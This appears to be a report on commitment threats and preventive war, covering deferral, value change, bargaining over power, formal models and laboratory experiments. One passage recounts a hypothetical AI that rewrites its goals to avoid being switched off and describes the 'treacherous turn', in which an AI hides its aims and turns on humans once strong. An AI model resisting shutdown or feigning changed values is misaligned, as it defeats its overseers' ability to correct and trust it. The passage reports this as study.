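# Deferral and Value Change as Responses to Commitment Threats

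## Commitment threats and two ways to answer them

A commitment threat is a threat to do harm if another party takes a named step, backed by something that makes the threatener likely to carry it out. States make such threats about weapons and borders, firms about prices, and unions about strikes. In one variety, an adversary threatens to strike another party if that party grows beyond a certain strength, but the adversary will be able to strike only for a limited time. Besides fighting or giving in, the threatened party has two less obvious responses, deferral and value change. Deferral means staying weak until the danger has passed and growing afterwards. Value change means coming to want different things, so that the adversary no longer has a reason to strike or anything to gain by threatening.

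The economist Thomas Schelling supplied most of the vocabulary for this subject in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He shared the 2005 Nobel prize in economics for work in game theory, the study of choices where the best option depends on what others choose. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, argues that the book changed the direction of the field. Most game theorists of the 1950s used models that recorded only what each group of players could guarantee itself by cooperating. These models left out who moves first, who knows what, and who can bind himself in advance. Reinhard Selten, who later developed the analysis of games played in sequence, remarked in 1964 that the cooperative approach had assumed away the problem of commitment.

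### Threats, promises and credibility

In the university lecture notes *National Security Strategy*, Slantchev (2014) defines a threat as a pledge to punish an opponent who acts against one's wishes, and a promise as a pledge to reward an opponent who complies. A threat burdens its maker only if it fails, because a threat that works doesn't have to be carried out, while a promise burdens its maker only if it succeeds.

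When the time comes to carry out a threat or promise, its maker may no longer have a reason to do so. A kidnapper may want to let his prisoner go, and the prisoner may be desperate to promise silence, but once free the prisoner will have good reason to talk to the police. Both know this, so the promise is worthless to both. A threat or promise is credible when its maker would have reason to carry it out at the time, or would be unable to avoid it.

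A commitment makes a threat credible by removing the option of backing down or attaching a penalty to it beforehand. Schelling imagines a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but would like to pay $16,000. Saying that he will go no higher achieves little, because the seller knows he would. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person that he will pay no more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he does. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in all, so he would really refuse it. If the seller can see the bet, the seller must take $16,000 or lose the sale. The buyer gains by having fewer good options than before. An army does the same when it burns the bridge behind it, as does a government that hands the decision to retaliate to a less hesitant officer, or one that stakes its reputation so publicly that retreat would be worse than fighting.

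Schelling used "threat" only for a pledge to do something one would rather not do when the time came. If the speaker would want to do it anyway, he preferred "warning", as when a householder tells a trespasser that he will call the police. Here, "threat" covers both, because an adversary who fears a growing rival may well want to strike once the rival has grown. Its own interest would then commit it to striking, so it would not need to bind itself in advance.

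### Reasoning from the end

Game theorists use backward induction to find out whether a threat is credible: they start with the last decision in a sequence and work back to the first. Slantchev demonstrates this on a simplified version of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, in which the United States chooses between attacking the Soviet missile sites and blockading the island.

If the Americans attack, the Soviets will fight, because fighting gives each side a payoff of −10, while giving way would leave the Soviets with −15. If the Americans blockade, the Soviets can respect the blockade, for payoffs of 2 to the Americans and −2 to themselves, or try to run it. If they try to run it, the Americans move last, and they too will fight, because fighting gives them −10 and backing down −15. The Soviets can foresee this, so they respect the blockade and get −2 rather than −10. The Americans therefore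 expect −10 from an attack and 2 from a blockade, and they blockade. Both sides are willing to fight if necessary, so the outcome depends on which side has to take the step that would start the fighting.

The same reasoning applies when an adversary threatens to strike another party if it grows more powerful. The adversary decides last, after the other party has grown. If striking would then serve the adversary better than holding back, the threatened party should expect growth to bring a strike, and so should not grow. But if the adversary cannot strike after some date, growth is safe from then on, and the threatened party has a reason to wait until then. The adversary can work this out too, so the possibility of waiting does not settle the matter by itself.

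### Deterrence and compellence

Some threats aim to stop another party from starting something, and others aim to make it act. Schelling (1966), in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his *Arms and Influence*, kept the word "deterrence" for the first kind and coined "compellence" for the second. A party making a deterrent threat sets it up, for example by laying a minefield, and then waits, for years if necessary, while the other side decides whether to cross. A party making a compellent threat usually has to begin doing harm, or start something that will do harm, and continue until the other side complies. A compellent threat therefore needs a deadline that gives the other side enough time to comply but not so much that it can ignore the threat.

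A party that complies with a deterrent threat also loses little face, because it can give other reasons for holding back. China did not have to admit that American threats kept it from taking the island of Quemoy, since it could always say that it would do so when it chose. When told to remove its missiles from Cuba, the Soviet Union could hardly claim that it had been about to do so anyway. Because other reasons are available, holding back in response to a deterrent threat proves little about the party's actual motive.

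*The Art of Commitment* makes two further points that matter for anyone thinking of waiting out a threat. First, a threat must come with an assurance. "One more step and I shoot" deters only if the listener believes that he will not be shot for standing still. A party that expects an attack whatever it does has no reason for restraint, and may have a reason to strike first. Second, commitments are rarely exact, so an opponent can edge across a vague boundary in steps too small to provoke a response, a practice known as salami tactics. Schelling had already observed that threateners answer this by tying their threats to things they can see, and so may punish people for carrying weapons when they really object to the weapons being used. The level of power that triggers a strike may likewise be a crude and visible stand-in for the danger the adversary has in mind.

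### Preventive threats and extortion

A preventive threat is a commitment threat made to stop the other party from becoming dangerous. Extortion is a commitment threat made to win a concession.

Schelling gives a case that comes close to the first: a nation is about to acquire a surprise-attack weapon against which there is no defence, and its enemy may make a desperate attempt to strike while it still can. The enemy wants only to keep the nation from having the weapon, and a strike would serve that purpose directly. His example of extortion comes from Shakespeare's *Measure for Measure*. Angelo, governing in the Duke's absence, holds a man he means to execute. When the man's sister comes to plead for him, Angelo threatens to torture her brother unless she submits to him. Torture became useful to Angelo only once there was someone who cared about the prisoner and could hear the threat.

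So a change of values that would remove one of these threats may do nothing about the other. The enemy in the first case would lose its reason to strike if the nation's aims no longer conflicted with the enemy's. It would still have a reason if the nation merely stopped minding being bombed, because an armed rival that is indifferent to retaliation is more dangerous to face than an ordinary one. Angelo's threat, by contrast, would gain him nothing if it was clear that the sister did not care what happened to her brother, or that she would never yield whatever happened to him. If she came to sympathize with Angelo's wishes, he would get what he was after.

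The two threats also differ in whether the victim can wait. The nation meets its enemy's demand every day that it does not build the weapon, and it can keep doing so until the enemy is no longer able to strike. Angelo wants an answer, so the sister's delay amounts to a refusal. Real threats can mix the two, as when a state threatens war over a rival's weapons and also demands territory. And once the rival has crossed the line, waiting may no longer satisfy a preventive threat. This happened over Cuba, where American warnings against installing missiles failed and President Kennedy then had to compel their removal. The threatened party can wait safely only when the threat is tied to a threshold, meaning the level of power or capability at which the adversary prefers striking to holding back.

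### The two responses defined

Deferral means staying below the threshold until the lapse, which is when the adversary can no longer strike or no longer gains by striking. A party that defers keeps the same values and intends to pursue them later.

Value change means altering what one ultimately wants, as opposed to one's beliefs, conduct or capabilities. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020), a paper on artificial agents able to rewrite their own goals, uses the usual distinction between final goals, which an agent values for their own sake, and instrumental goals, which it pursues as means. Only a change in final goals counts as value change here. The house buyer's bet changes his incentives by penalizing him for overpaying, but it is not value change, because he wants the house and his money just as he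 did before.

Economists mostly treat final goals as fixed. Myerson explains that they find this useful because a theorist free to adjust people's preferences could "solve" poverty by teaching the poor to love it. The same worry applies to value change as a response to threats, because a party that learned to love weakness would also be at peace with its adversary. The sensible guard is to judge the change by the values the party held before making it. Miller and colleagues adopt this test, holding that a rational agent rewrites its goals only if it expects the change to serve its present ones. Normally this requires that other agents can see at least part of the change and will treat the agent better as a result.

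They open with a story of how this might happen. An artificial agent that wants only paperclips realises that its programmers will probably switch it off. It considers promising to look after their welfare, but realises that it would break the promise once it no longer feared them, and that they would guess this. So it rewrites its goals to give equal weight to paperclips and to the programmers' desires, because it expects this to produce more paperclips than being switched off would. Much later, when it is strong enough to overpower humanity, it no longer wants to.

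At the outset, the agent would have preferred to keep its old goal, persuade people that it had changed, and turn on them once it was safe. Writers on AI call this the treacherous turn. It combines deferral with deception and involves no value change. Deferral does not require deception, since a party can defer while saying openly that it means to grow when it can.

Deferral and value change differ from several other responses. Permanent submission means staying below the threshold even after the threat lapses, and until then an observer may be unable to tell it from deferral. Defiance means crossing the threshold while the adversary can still strike, in the hope that it is bluffing or that the blow will be bearable. Giving up capabilities puts the threshold out of reach, as when two countries that want to keep an island out of military use destroy whatever made it useful. This may calm an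 adversary as effectively as value change would, but it still limits the party after the threat lapses, when deferral would have left it free to grow.

The last is bargaining, in which each side gives something in return for the other's restraint. A hypothetical game of Slantchev's, in which Israel and the Palestinians trade land for security in alternating steps, shows how easily it breaks down. Completing the exchange would give each side 5, and stopping at the outset gives Israel 1 and the Palestinians nothing. But at the final step Israel can get 6 by keeping the last piece of land, which leaves the Palestinians with 3, so they do better to stop one step earlier and get 4. Expecting that, Israel stops before them, and the same reasoning applies at each earlier step, so the exchange never starts. Slantchev thinks that real negotiators, unsure of each other's incentives, would probably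 get a few steps further, though not to the end. A party that is growing stronger faces the same difficulty, known as the commitment problem, when it promises not to misuse its strength.

### An example in numbers

A small example, constructed for this report, makes the later comparisons easier to follow. The threatened party gets 1 in each period it spends below the threshold and 3 in each period it spends above it. If the adversary strikes, the party gets 0 in that period and every later one. Each period of delay multiplies a payoff's present value by 0.9. This discount factor can represent impatience, or a one-in-ten chance each period that everything ends for unrelated reasons.

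Staying below the threshold forever is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Crossing immediately and coming to no harm is worth 30, while crossing and being hit immediately is worth 0.

Suppose the threatened party thinks the adversary will strike with probability *q* on seeing it cross, and will otherwise leave it alone for good. On these figures, crossing is worth 30 × (1 − *q*), which beats permanent submission only when *q* is below two thirds. An adversary can therefore deter crossing without being certain to strike, as long as the threatened party thinks the probability of a strike is above two thirds.

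Deferral is worth between 10 and 30, and more the sooner the lapse comes, provided the adversary does not attack before then. Value change may let the party cross the threshold immediately. But each period above the threshold might be worth less than 3 by the party's original values, because it would now spend some of its power on things it did not previously care about.

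## Why the threat is tied to a threshold

Wars destroy part of what the two sides are fighting over, so some peaceful division would usually leave both better off. The leading explanation in political science for why a rising power gets attacked anyway also indicates how far it can grow before its adversary prefers to strike.

### The commitment problem

Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), poses the puzzle with two states dividing a territory. Suppose one state would win a war with probability 0.6, and fighting would destroy a fifth of the territory's value. War is worth 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 to that state, so it will accept any share of at least 0.48. The other state can offer 0.48 and keep 0.52, whereas fighting would leave it with an expected 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. The difference of 0.2 is the value the war would have destroyed. Different odds would change the size of the concession,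 but as long as both states know the odds, the other state does better by conceding than by fighting.

In a 1995 article that Powell builds on, James Fearon gave three reasons why states might fight anyway. They may hide their strength or resolve from each other, they may be disputing something they cannot divide, or one of them may be unable to commit to a bargain that it will later want to break. The third reason is the commitment problem. No authority stands above states to enforce their agreements, so a state that expects to be much stronger next year cannot convincingly promise to keep its demands as modest as they are now. Its adversary foresees the larger demands and may fight while its odds are still good, although both states would be better off with an enforceable promise.

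Fearon argued that the adversary, even if it doesn't expect an attack, fears the peace it would have to accept once its rival had grown stronger. The terms of that peace depend on both what the rival will want and what it will be able to do.

Better information doesn't always make a settlement more likely either. Powell points out that Britain and Germany moved further from a settlement in 1939 as each learned what the other wanted, which shouldn't have happened if uncertainty were the whole cause of war. After Hitler occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia, Britain grew surer of his aims and less willing to satisfy them. A few days before the war, Lord Halifax, the foreign secretary, wrote that he could see no way of accommodating him.

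Powell finds the same mechanism in disputes that look different. When striking first brings a large advantage, a state that holds back gives that advantage to its opponent. When two states contest strategic high ground, as Israel and Syria did over the Golan in 1967, whichever gets it can demand more afterwards. In each case, a large and rapid shift in power makes promises about later conduct worthless.

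### A threshold from a two-period model

*Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux, 2011) reduces the problem to two periods. The threatened party is the rising side, and its adversary is the declining side. In each period, the rising side proposes how to divide a territory worth 1, and the declining side accepts or goes to war. A war ends the game. The winner holds the whole territory from then on, and each side suffers a one-time loss from the fighting.

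Let *p*₁ be the rising side's chance of winning a war in the first period and *p*₂ its chance in the second. Let *c* be the declining side's cost of war, and *d* its discount factor, the weight it gives to the second period relative to the first. Both sides know all these numbers. To keep the arithmetic simple, let each side value territory in proportion to its size.

Backward induction starts with the second period. If the declining side fights then, it wins the territory with probability 1 − *p*₂ and loses *c* either way, so it expects 1 − *p*₂ − *c*. The rising side has no reason to offer more, so it offers exactly that amount.

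In the first period, a war would give the declining side a chance of 1 − *p*₁ to hold the territory for both periods, which is worth

(1 + *d*)(1 − *p*₁) − *c*.

The best it can get from peace is the whole territory now, followed by the small offer it expects next period:

1 + *d*(1 − *p*₂ − *c*).

If the value of war is higher, nothing the rising side can offer will prevent it. Subtracting 1 + *d* from both expressions leaves −(1 + *d*)*p*₁ − *c* for war and −*dp*₂ − *dc* for peace. War is therefore better when *dp*₂ is greater than (1 + *d*)*p*₁ + (1 − *d*)*c*, or, dividing by *d*, when

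*p*₂ > *p*₁(1 + *d*)/*d* + *c*(1 − *d*)/*d*.

With *p*₁ = 0.3, *d* = 0.9 and *c* = 0.1, the threshold on the right-hand side is 0.633 + 0.011, or about 0.64. The adversary will accept a rise in its rival's chance of winning from 0.3 to 0.6 if the rival concedes enough in the meantime, but it will attack if that chance is about to rise to 0.7.

Suppose the chance is going to rise to 0.8. Fighting now is worth 1.9 × 0.7 − 0.1 = 1.23 to the declining side. If the rising side has the same discount factor and cost of war, fighting is worth 1.9 × 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.47 to it. Splitting the territory 70–30 in both periods would give them 1.33 and 0.57, so both would prefer that to war. But in the second period the rising side will offer 0.1 instead of 0.7, because that is all the declining side could then expect from a war. Even if the rising side gives up the whole territory in the first period, the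 declining side gets only 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 1.09, which is less than the 1.23 it expects from fighting now, so it fights.

The declining side fights in the first period, when the rising side's chance of winning is still only 0.3. It strikes because of the strength it expects the rising side to gain, so current weakness does not protect a party whose adversary foresees a sudden rise in its strength.

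### What moves the threshold

The threshold of 0.64 applies only to a rising side that gives up all the territory in the first period. If it keeps a tenth, the threshold falls to 0.53. If it keeps two tenths, the threshold is 0.42, and at three tenths it is 0.31, which leaves almost no room to grow. The threshold therefore depends on present concessions as well as on weapons, and a side that wants to grow faster has to concede more first.

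A more patient adversary is more dangerous. With no discounting, the limit falls to 0.60. An adversary that gave the second period half the weight of the first would never strike, because a war would be worth 0.95 to it, less than the 1 it would get from holding the whole territory for a single period.

Raising the cost of war does surprisingly little at first. Tripling *c* to 0.3 lifts the limit only from 0.64 to 0.67. The declining side pays the cost if it fights now, but if it waits, the rising side will take advantage of that same cost to offer it less later. Once *c* is above about a third, however, fighting now is worth less than one period with the whole territory, and no amount of later growth will provoke a strike. (Chadefaux's formula no longer applies here, because it would have the declining side accept less than nothing in the second period.)

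The 0.64 limit depends heavily on there being only two periods, because one period of full concession then accounts for more than half of everything at stake. If the contest went on forever, with a single jump in power after the first period, the same reasoning would put the limit at about 0.33, barely above the starting point of 0.3. So 0.64 illustrates the idea but can't be used to estimate the safe level in any real case. If power instead rose in many small steps, each step might be small enough to tolerate.

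### Bargaining over power itself

Chadefaux then asks why the rising side doesn't offer to limit its growth. Earlier models mostly treated the shift in power as a given, although states regularly negotiate over weapons, troop positions and territory. He adds a stock of military resources to the game. An offer now divides the resources as well as the territory, and the division of resources in the first period determines the odds of winning in the second.

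With this one change, every equilibrium is peaceful, no matter how large the shift would otherwise have been. The proof uses an offer that leaves the balance of resources unchanged and divides the first period's territory according to the present odds. With the numbers above, the declining side would get 0.7 now and 0.6 later (the present odds minus the cost of war), for a total of 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 1.24, slightly more than the 1.23 it expects from war. The rising side would get 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.66, compared with 0.47 from war. Since the rising side can always make an offer that both sides prefer to fighting, it will never choose one that leads to war.

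An agreed limit on power keeps the rising side below the threshold. It works here where a promise of moderation fails, because a state that has scrapped its battleships cannot use them to demand more next year. The limit is not quite deferral, because Chadefaux's game ends after two periods and the limit never expires to let the rising side grow again.

He gives several historical examples. In the eighteenth century the French minister Choiseul limited the rebuilt navy to two thirds the size of Britain's to avoid provoking a preventive attack. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the fleets of five powers and led to the destruction of 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. The European Coal and Steel Community of 1951 put two industries essential to war under a common authority, which could fine members but had no force of its own. Its monitoring would still have given France early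 warning of German rearmament, without holding back Germany's economy as the Versailles treaty had.

Chadefaux suspects that such cases are more common than they look, because states that expect trouble often restrain themselves without any negotiation. That is plausible, and Choiseul's navy fits it well. But this kind of restraint also makes the argument hard to test, because it leaves little evidence of why a state didn't rise. A power shift may end peacefully because the rising state quietly held back, or because its adversary never considered striking.

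### When the sides cannot trade power

Chadefaux himself describes several situations in which the bargain fails. Some capabilities, such as a first nuclear weapon, cannot be acquired in parts, so a state may have to choose between a limit too weak to satisfy the adversary and one so severe that the adversary becomes the dangerous party. Knowledge, morale and training are also hard to hand over. He thinks this matters less than it seems, because they win wars only in combination with weapons, territory and people, which a state can give up.

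Often the same thing provides both power and prosperity. A larger territory feeds more people and supports a larger army, and China would hardly give up economic growth to reassure its neighbours. Fearon found in an unpublished 1996 paper that bargaining over such things could still keep the peace. Chadefaux shows that this result depends on both sides valuing the future equally. If the rising side is much less patient, it will refuse the large early concessions that the declining side needs as insurance, and there may be no division that both accept. He infers that a patient declining autocracy facing an impatient rising democracy would be the most dangerous pair, but adds that a state's discount rate is hard to observe.

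Third parties make it harder for a rising state to reassure a declining one. A rising state may have a declining neighbour to the east and another neighbour to the west. If it weakens itself to reassure the east, it will get worse terms from the west. If it fights the eastern neighbour instead, it might lose, but victory would add territory and so strengthen its position in the west. Chadefaux shows that the rising state may prefer to fight even when everyone knows the odds. His model excludes alliances and any dealings between the two neighbours, so it proves only that the difficulty can arise. A rising state with more neighbours loses more by making a concession to one of them.

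Leaders may also find it politically dangerous to give up power. Japanese prime minister Hamaguchi signed the London Naval Agreement of 1930, which the army and many right-wing politicians regarded as treason, and faced an assassination attempt the same year. A leader who accepts limits also cannot guarantee that a successor will respect them, so the commitment problem recurs within the government that accepted them.

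### Enforcing a limit

In Chadefaux's model, a state that gives up resources in the first period cannot rebuild them before the odds take effect, but real states can rearm. *Explaining peace during long and rapid power shifts* (Frendem, Joseph and Spaniel, 2025) allows for this in a model with no fixed end. In every period, the rising state decides whether to arm, which is costly but makes it stronger immediately. After that decision, the declining state chooses between going to war and proposing a division.

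By the time the declining state notices a breach, power has already shifted, and fighting will not undo the shift. If the rising state could take only one such step, the declining state would have no reason to punish it afterwards, and an agreement not to arm would be worthless. The threat of punishment therefore depends on the further steps the rising state could still take.

Frendem and colleagues show that a long enough series of steps can make the threat credible even if each step is small. A war would settle the dispute and let the rising state spend its arms budget on other things. To keep the peace while the rising state continues to arm, the declining state has to compensate it each period for that lost spending. Beyond a certain number of remaining steps, the total compensation exceeds the cost of a war, and the declining state prefers to fight.

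Both states can avoid this outcome through what Frendem and colleagues call a grand bargain. The declining state concedes more than preventing war today requires, and it repeats the offer every period. In return, the rising state stops arming. If the rising state arms again, the declining state goes to war. If the declining state reduces its offer, the rising state resumes arming, which also leads to war. Neither side wants war, because the bargain avoids losses from fighting and spending on weapons, and they share the savings. The bargain works only if a single step of arming adds less power than those savings are worth.

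This result is weaker than Chadefaux's, in which every equilibrium is peaceful. Here war remains an equilibrium under the same conditions as the bargain, because the threat that sustains the bargain also makes war a reasonable choice if both sides expect it. Limits on power can therefore keep the peace without an outside enforcer, but whether they do depends on what each side expects of the other.

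The model also changes what a threshold is, because an adversary's reason to fight a rising state is strong when that state has many steps left and weak when it has nearly finished rising. When the rise is a single large leap, such as a first nuclear weapon, the threat depends on the adversary detecting the leap in time to strike before it is complete. Secret arming complicates the threat further.

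Frendem and colleagues illustrate the bargain with Britain and Russia in Central Asia. They classify Britain's concessions of 1873, 1885 and 1895 as appeasement, the smallest concessions that would avoid war, because Russia kept expanding after each one. Around 1900, new Russian railways led the British government to expect Russia's demands to come much faster and the threat to India to grow. In 1902 Edward Grey, later foreign secretary, rejected further piecemeal concessions as intolerable and saw the choice as either resisting Russia everywhere or reaching a general settlement. In the Anglo-Russian Convention of 1907, Russia agreed not to seek a port on the Indian Ocean or build railways in the British sphere. Its foreign minister, Izvolsky, told the British that any Russian action in Afghanistan would break the convention and amount to an act of war. Russia also dropped a planned railway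 to the Afghan border.

The case fits the model but is not a clean test, because Japan had just defeated Russia and Britain was worried about a rising Germany. It is also impossible to know how long the bargain would have lasted, since the Soviet government repudiated the Tsar's treaties in 1918. Frendem and colleagues also find that economic growth can undermine such an agreement even if nobody cheats. The agreement survives a moderate shift caused by growth, but a larger one forces the two sides to renegotiate.

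Powell raises a further difficulty for any arrangement that requires the adversary to keep its forces ready. If maintaining those forces indefinitely would cost more than trying to eliminate the threat, the adversary may prefer to fight. A threatened party can therefore be attacked even if it stays below the threshold.

### Laboratory tests

Historical statistics give the theory only modest support. Frendem and colleagues cite a study which found that expected shifts in power predict conflict but explain less than 1 percent of the variation in it. Researchers can at least set the odds themselves in a laboratory.

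Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022), in *Preventive Wars*, had students at Nanjing Audit University play a two-stage game for 20 rounds. In each stage the rising player offered the declining player part of a 10-token pie, and the declining player accepted or fought. The winner of a fight took 20 tokens, the value of both pies, and fighting cost each player 5. In the baseline version the declining player had an 80 percent chance of winning in the first stage and a 30 percent chance in the second. Fighting in the first stage was therefore worth 20 × 0.8 − 5 = 11 tokens on average, one more than the rising player could offer then.

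Other versions changed one feature each. Theory predicts war in every round of some versions and in no round of the others.

| Version of the game | Prediction | Rounds with a first-stage war |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | War | 56.6% |
| Declining player's first-stage chance is 70% | Peace | 41.0% |
| Rising player's second-stage offer is binding | Peace | 44.3% |
| Players exchange messages first | War | 28.9% |
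| Same two players meet in every round | War | 37.4% |
| Fighting costs 9 tokens | Peace | 26.8% |
| Fighting costs 1 token | War | 71.8% |

The first-stage chance, binding offers and the cost of fighting all changed behaviour in the predicted direction. The players also acted as though they understood the commitment problem. Rising players in the baseline game gave away an average of 8.3 tokens in the first stage and only about half a token in the second. Rising players could announce their second-stage offers in advance, but declining players ignored announcements that weren't binding.

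However, the predictions of certain war or certain peace failed badly. Theory predicts war when players can only talk and peace when the rising player can make a binding offer, but wars were less frequent when players could only talk. One reason is that in 42.2 percent of cases the rising player's binding offer was below the 11 tokens that fighting was worth. War followed 59.8 percent of these low offers, compared with 31.8 percent of offers that were high enough.

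Attitudes to fairness and risk probably explain much of the unexpected peace in the baseline game. A first-stage offer of 10 tokens was certain and was half the total available, while fighting carried a one-in-five chance of losing 5. Some pairs who could exchange messages settled on 5 tokens in each stage instead. States with more at stake than the ten dollars or so that students earned on average may weigh fairness and risk differently.

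The experiment also tests Chadefaux's threshold less directly than it appears to. Abbink and colleagues varied the declining player's initial strength but not how strong the rising player would become. The later odds hardly matter in their game, because a player who has accepted a large first offer would lose it by fighting in the second stage. Rising players could not offer to remain weak, so the experiment did not test bargaining over power.

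Abbink and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Tingley (2011) that varied how much the players valued the future. Preventive wars became more common when players valued it more, as one would expect from Chadefaux's formula.

The cost of fighting had the clearest effect in Nanjing. When the rising player offered 10 tokens, 65.2 percent of declining players fought if fighting cost 1 token, but only 7.8 percent fought if it cost 9, and war almost disappeared in the later rounds. Cost matters more here than in Chadefaux's model because a declining player who accepts 10 tokens keeps them whatever a war would have cost, so each extra token of cost increases the advantage of peace over war by a full token.

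## Waiting until the adversary can no longer strike

An agreed limit on power reassures an adversary because the rising side gives up the ability to demand more later. A party that defers still intends to grow, and an adversary who knows this has less reason not to strike.

The case for deferral has five premises:

1. The party can afford to wait.
2. The adversary's ability to strike, or its reason for striking, will lapse.
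3. Until then, the adversary will not strike a party that stays below the threshold.
4. The party will still have the same aims after the lapse.
5. Crossing the threshold will then be safe.

If all five hold, deferral beats permanent submission however long the wait. In the earlier example, the party gets 1 per period below the threshold and 3 above it, with a discount factor of 0.9. If it waits *n* periods and then crosses safely, it gets 10 + 20 × 0.9ⁿ. The 10 is what it would get by staying below for ever, and the rest is the present value of the extra 2 per period after the lapse. The total is about 22 for a wait of five periods, 17 for ten and 12 for twenty.

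### Costs, dates and aims

A long wait uses up most of the gain. Crossing immediately is worth 30 × (1 − *q*), where *q* is the probability of a strike, so a successful wait of five periods is better only if *q* is above 27 percent, and a wait of twenty periods only if *q* is above 59 percent. If the discount factor represents a 10 percent risk each period that everything ends, the party has only a 35 percent chance of surviving until a lapse ten periods away. The example also assumes that life below the threshold does not get worse, which is optimistic for a state under sanctions or a firm losing customers to larger rivals.

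The threat may never lapse. A weapon may become obsolete, a hostile leader may leave office, or an ally may close the bases from which the adversary would attack. But the adversary has strong reason to replace the weapon and find other bases, and the next leader may repeat the threat. A party can try to end the threat by building defences, but the adversary may count them as growth.

During a long wait, the party may also stop wanting what it was waiting for. Leaders die, and their successors may prefer to leave things as they are. The more certain the adversary is that the party will keep its aims, the more it has to fear from losing its ability to strike, and the stronger its reason to strike first. A party whose aims will probably fade is safer, but by its present values it gains less from waiting. The third and fourth premises are therefore in tension.

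Crossing may still be dangerous after the adversary loses its ability to strike. The adversary may recover that ability before the party has finished growing. Another state may also take over the threat, especially if it tolerated the party only while the party was weak.

### The foresight objection

Suppose both sides know that the adversary's last chance to strike will come after ten periods. If the adversary lets that chance pass, the party will cross the threshold and the adversary will have to live with a powerful rival. If it thinks this would be worse than the losses from a strike, it will use its last chance to strike, even though the party has stayed below the threshold the whole time. It has no reason to strike sooner, because the party is still weak and the losses from a strike have a lower present value the later they come.

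The party therefore gets ten quiet periods and then nothing:

1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … + 0.9⁹ = (1 − 0.9¹⁰)/(1 − 0.9) ≈ 6.5.

Staying below the threshold forever, under a threat that never lapses, is worth 10 to the party. The approaching lapse lowers the party's payoff by 3.5, even though it was supposed to be the party's opportunity. The party would be better off facing an adversary that could threaten it indefinitely. It would give up its chance to grow if it could do so credibly, for instance through an arms limit of the kind Chadefaux describes.

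Defiance is now more attractive, because crossing immediately is better than a wait that ends in a strike whenever *q* is below 78 percent, compared with 43 percent for a ten-period wait that succeeds. The temptation to cross grows as the date approaches. In the last quiet period, staying below is worth only 1, so crossing is better if there is more than a one-in-thirty chance that the adversary will fail to respond. An adversary that expects a last-minute crossing may strike before it happens, which shortens the wait further.

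### Why an adversary might let its last chance pass

An adversary that would strike in its own interest when the party crosses usually has the same interest in striking just before it loses the ability to, even if the party has done nothing. In both cases it compares what it would lose by striking with the harm a stronger rival would do. Deferral can work only if something makes the adversary decide differently in the two cases.

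One possibility is that the adversary doesn't know when it will lose the ability to strike, so it can't tell which chance is its last. Waiting one more period delays the losses that striking would bring, but risks losing the option. If that risk is small, the adversary may keep waiting until it is too late, but if it expects to lose the ability soon, it may strike at once.

The adversary may also lose more by striking a quiet party than by striking one that has just crossed a line, because allies who would support punishing a breach may refuse to support an unprovoked attack. Or the adversary may have committed itself in advance, like Schelling's house buyer, so that crossing the line triggers a response it would not otherwise choose. Such a commitment does not require it to strike before the lapse.

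If the adversary stops gaining from a strike because it has become secure, for instance by building its own defences, it can let the chance to strike pass without much fear. An adversary that is only getting weaker has more to fear from letting it pass. The party should therefore prefer to wait for its adversary to become safer, although that may also limit what the party can later do with its power.

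Research on power shifts supports the importance of cost. Lee (2006), in *When Are Power Shifts Dangerous?*, argues that the declining state's military strategy largely determines whether it fights. A state that plans to win quickly by manoeuvre is likely to go to war, while one that expects a long war of attrition lets the shift happen. Lee compares this explanation with three others using twelve power shifts among great powers between 1860 and 1945, a small sample for comparing four explanations.

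Fuerst's (2010) dissertation, *On the Strategic Implications of Power Shifts*, uses game-theoretic models to reach a similar conclusion. When the expected shift in power is small relative to what the declining state would lose by stopping it, the declining state does not strike and the rising state needn't reassure it. The rising state may even make threats to win further concessions. Fuerst argues that Germany did this in the 1930s, when it exploited France's unwillingness to act.

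When the shift in power is larger, the rising state must act to prevent an attack. In Fuerst's models, it can limit its growth in power or make political promises that it would suffer for breaking, but spending money only to show good intentions achieves nothing. He contrasts West Germany, which reassured France between 1949 and 1955 and could then rearm to a limited extent, with Egypt, whose leaders had domestic reasons for not reassuring Israel. He attributes Israel's 1956 attack in the Sinai largely to Egypt's failure to offer that reassurance. Three cases cannot establish the pattern, but Egypt's experience suggests that a party cannot count on silence to protect it while it waits.

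### Growing slowly instead

Growing in steps too small to be worth a war does not always avoid the problem. In Krainin's (2015) model, slow but persistent shifts in power can cause preventive war, though the war may come only after a delay. He uses these results to connect the commitment problem with power transition theory, an older body of work on the long-term rise and decline of great powers.

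A hypothetical example shows how small steps add up. Two sides divide a good that yields 1 per period forever. Both have a discount factor of 0.99, so the whole good is worth 100. A war costs each side 2. The rising side now has a 0.3 chance of winning, so fighting is worth 0.7 × 100 − 2 = 68 to the declining side.

Suppose first that the rising side's chance of winning increases once, to 0.32. It could then get 0.32 × 100 − 2 = 30 by fighting and will not settle for less, so the declining side can get at most 70 from the next period onward. If the declining side receives everything this period, peace is worth up to 1 + 0.99 × 70 = 70.3 to it, which is more than the 68 it would get by fighting now, so the two sides can avoid war.

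Now suppose the chance increases by 0.02 in each of ten periods, reaching 0.5. The rising side will then insist on at least 48, leaving at most 52. Even if the declining side receives everything during the ten periods, its total is only about 9.6 + 0.904 × 52 = 56.6. It will fight before the rise is complete, although it would have tolerated any one step on its own.

Slowing the increase helps little. In this case, peace is impossible if the rising side's chance jumps above about 0.34 in a single period, and spreading the increase over ten periods raises that limit only to about 0.37.

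In Krainin's result, when power rises slowly at first and then quickly, the declining side can collect concessions during the slow phase and fight before the fast one. This delay matters even more for deferral, because a deferring party's power stays flat for years and then jumps. Its adversary's early patience is therefore poor evidence of continued patience.

### When the adversary is recovering

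Deferral relies on the adversary's position weakening over time, but sometimes it grows stronger. A country that has just fought a long war may be unwilling to fight another, but its readiness may return in a few years. A rival that waits that long gives up its safest opportunity to act.

In the running example, suppose the adversary cannot strike for the next three periods but can strike in any period after that. Crossing the threshold now is worth 30. A party that waits until the adversary can strike again must stay below the threshold and gets 10.

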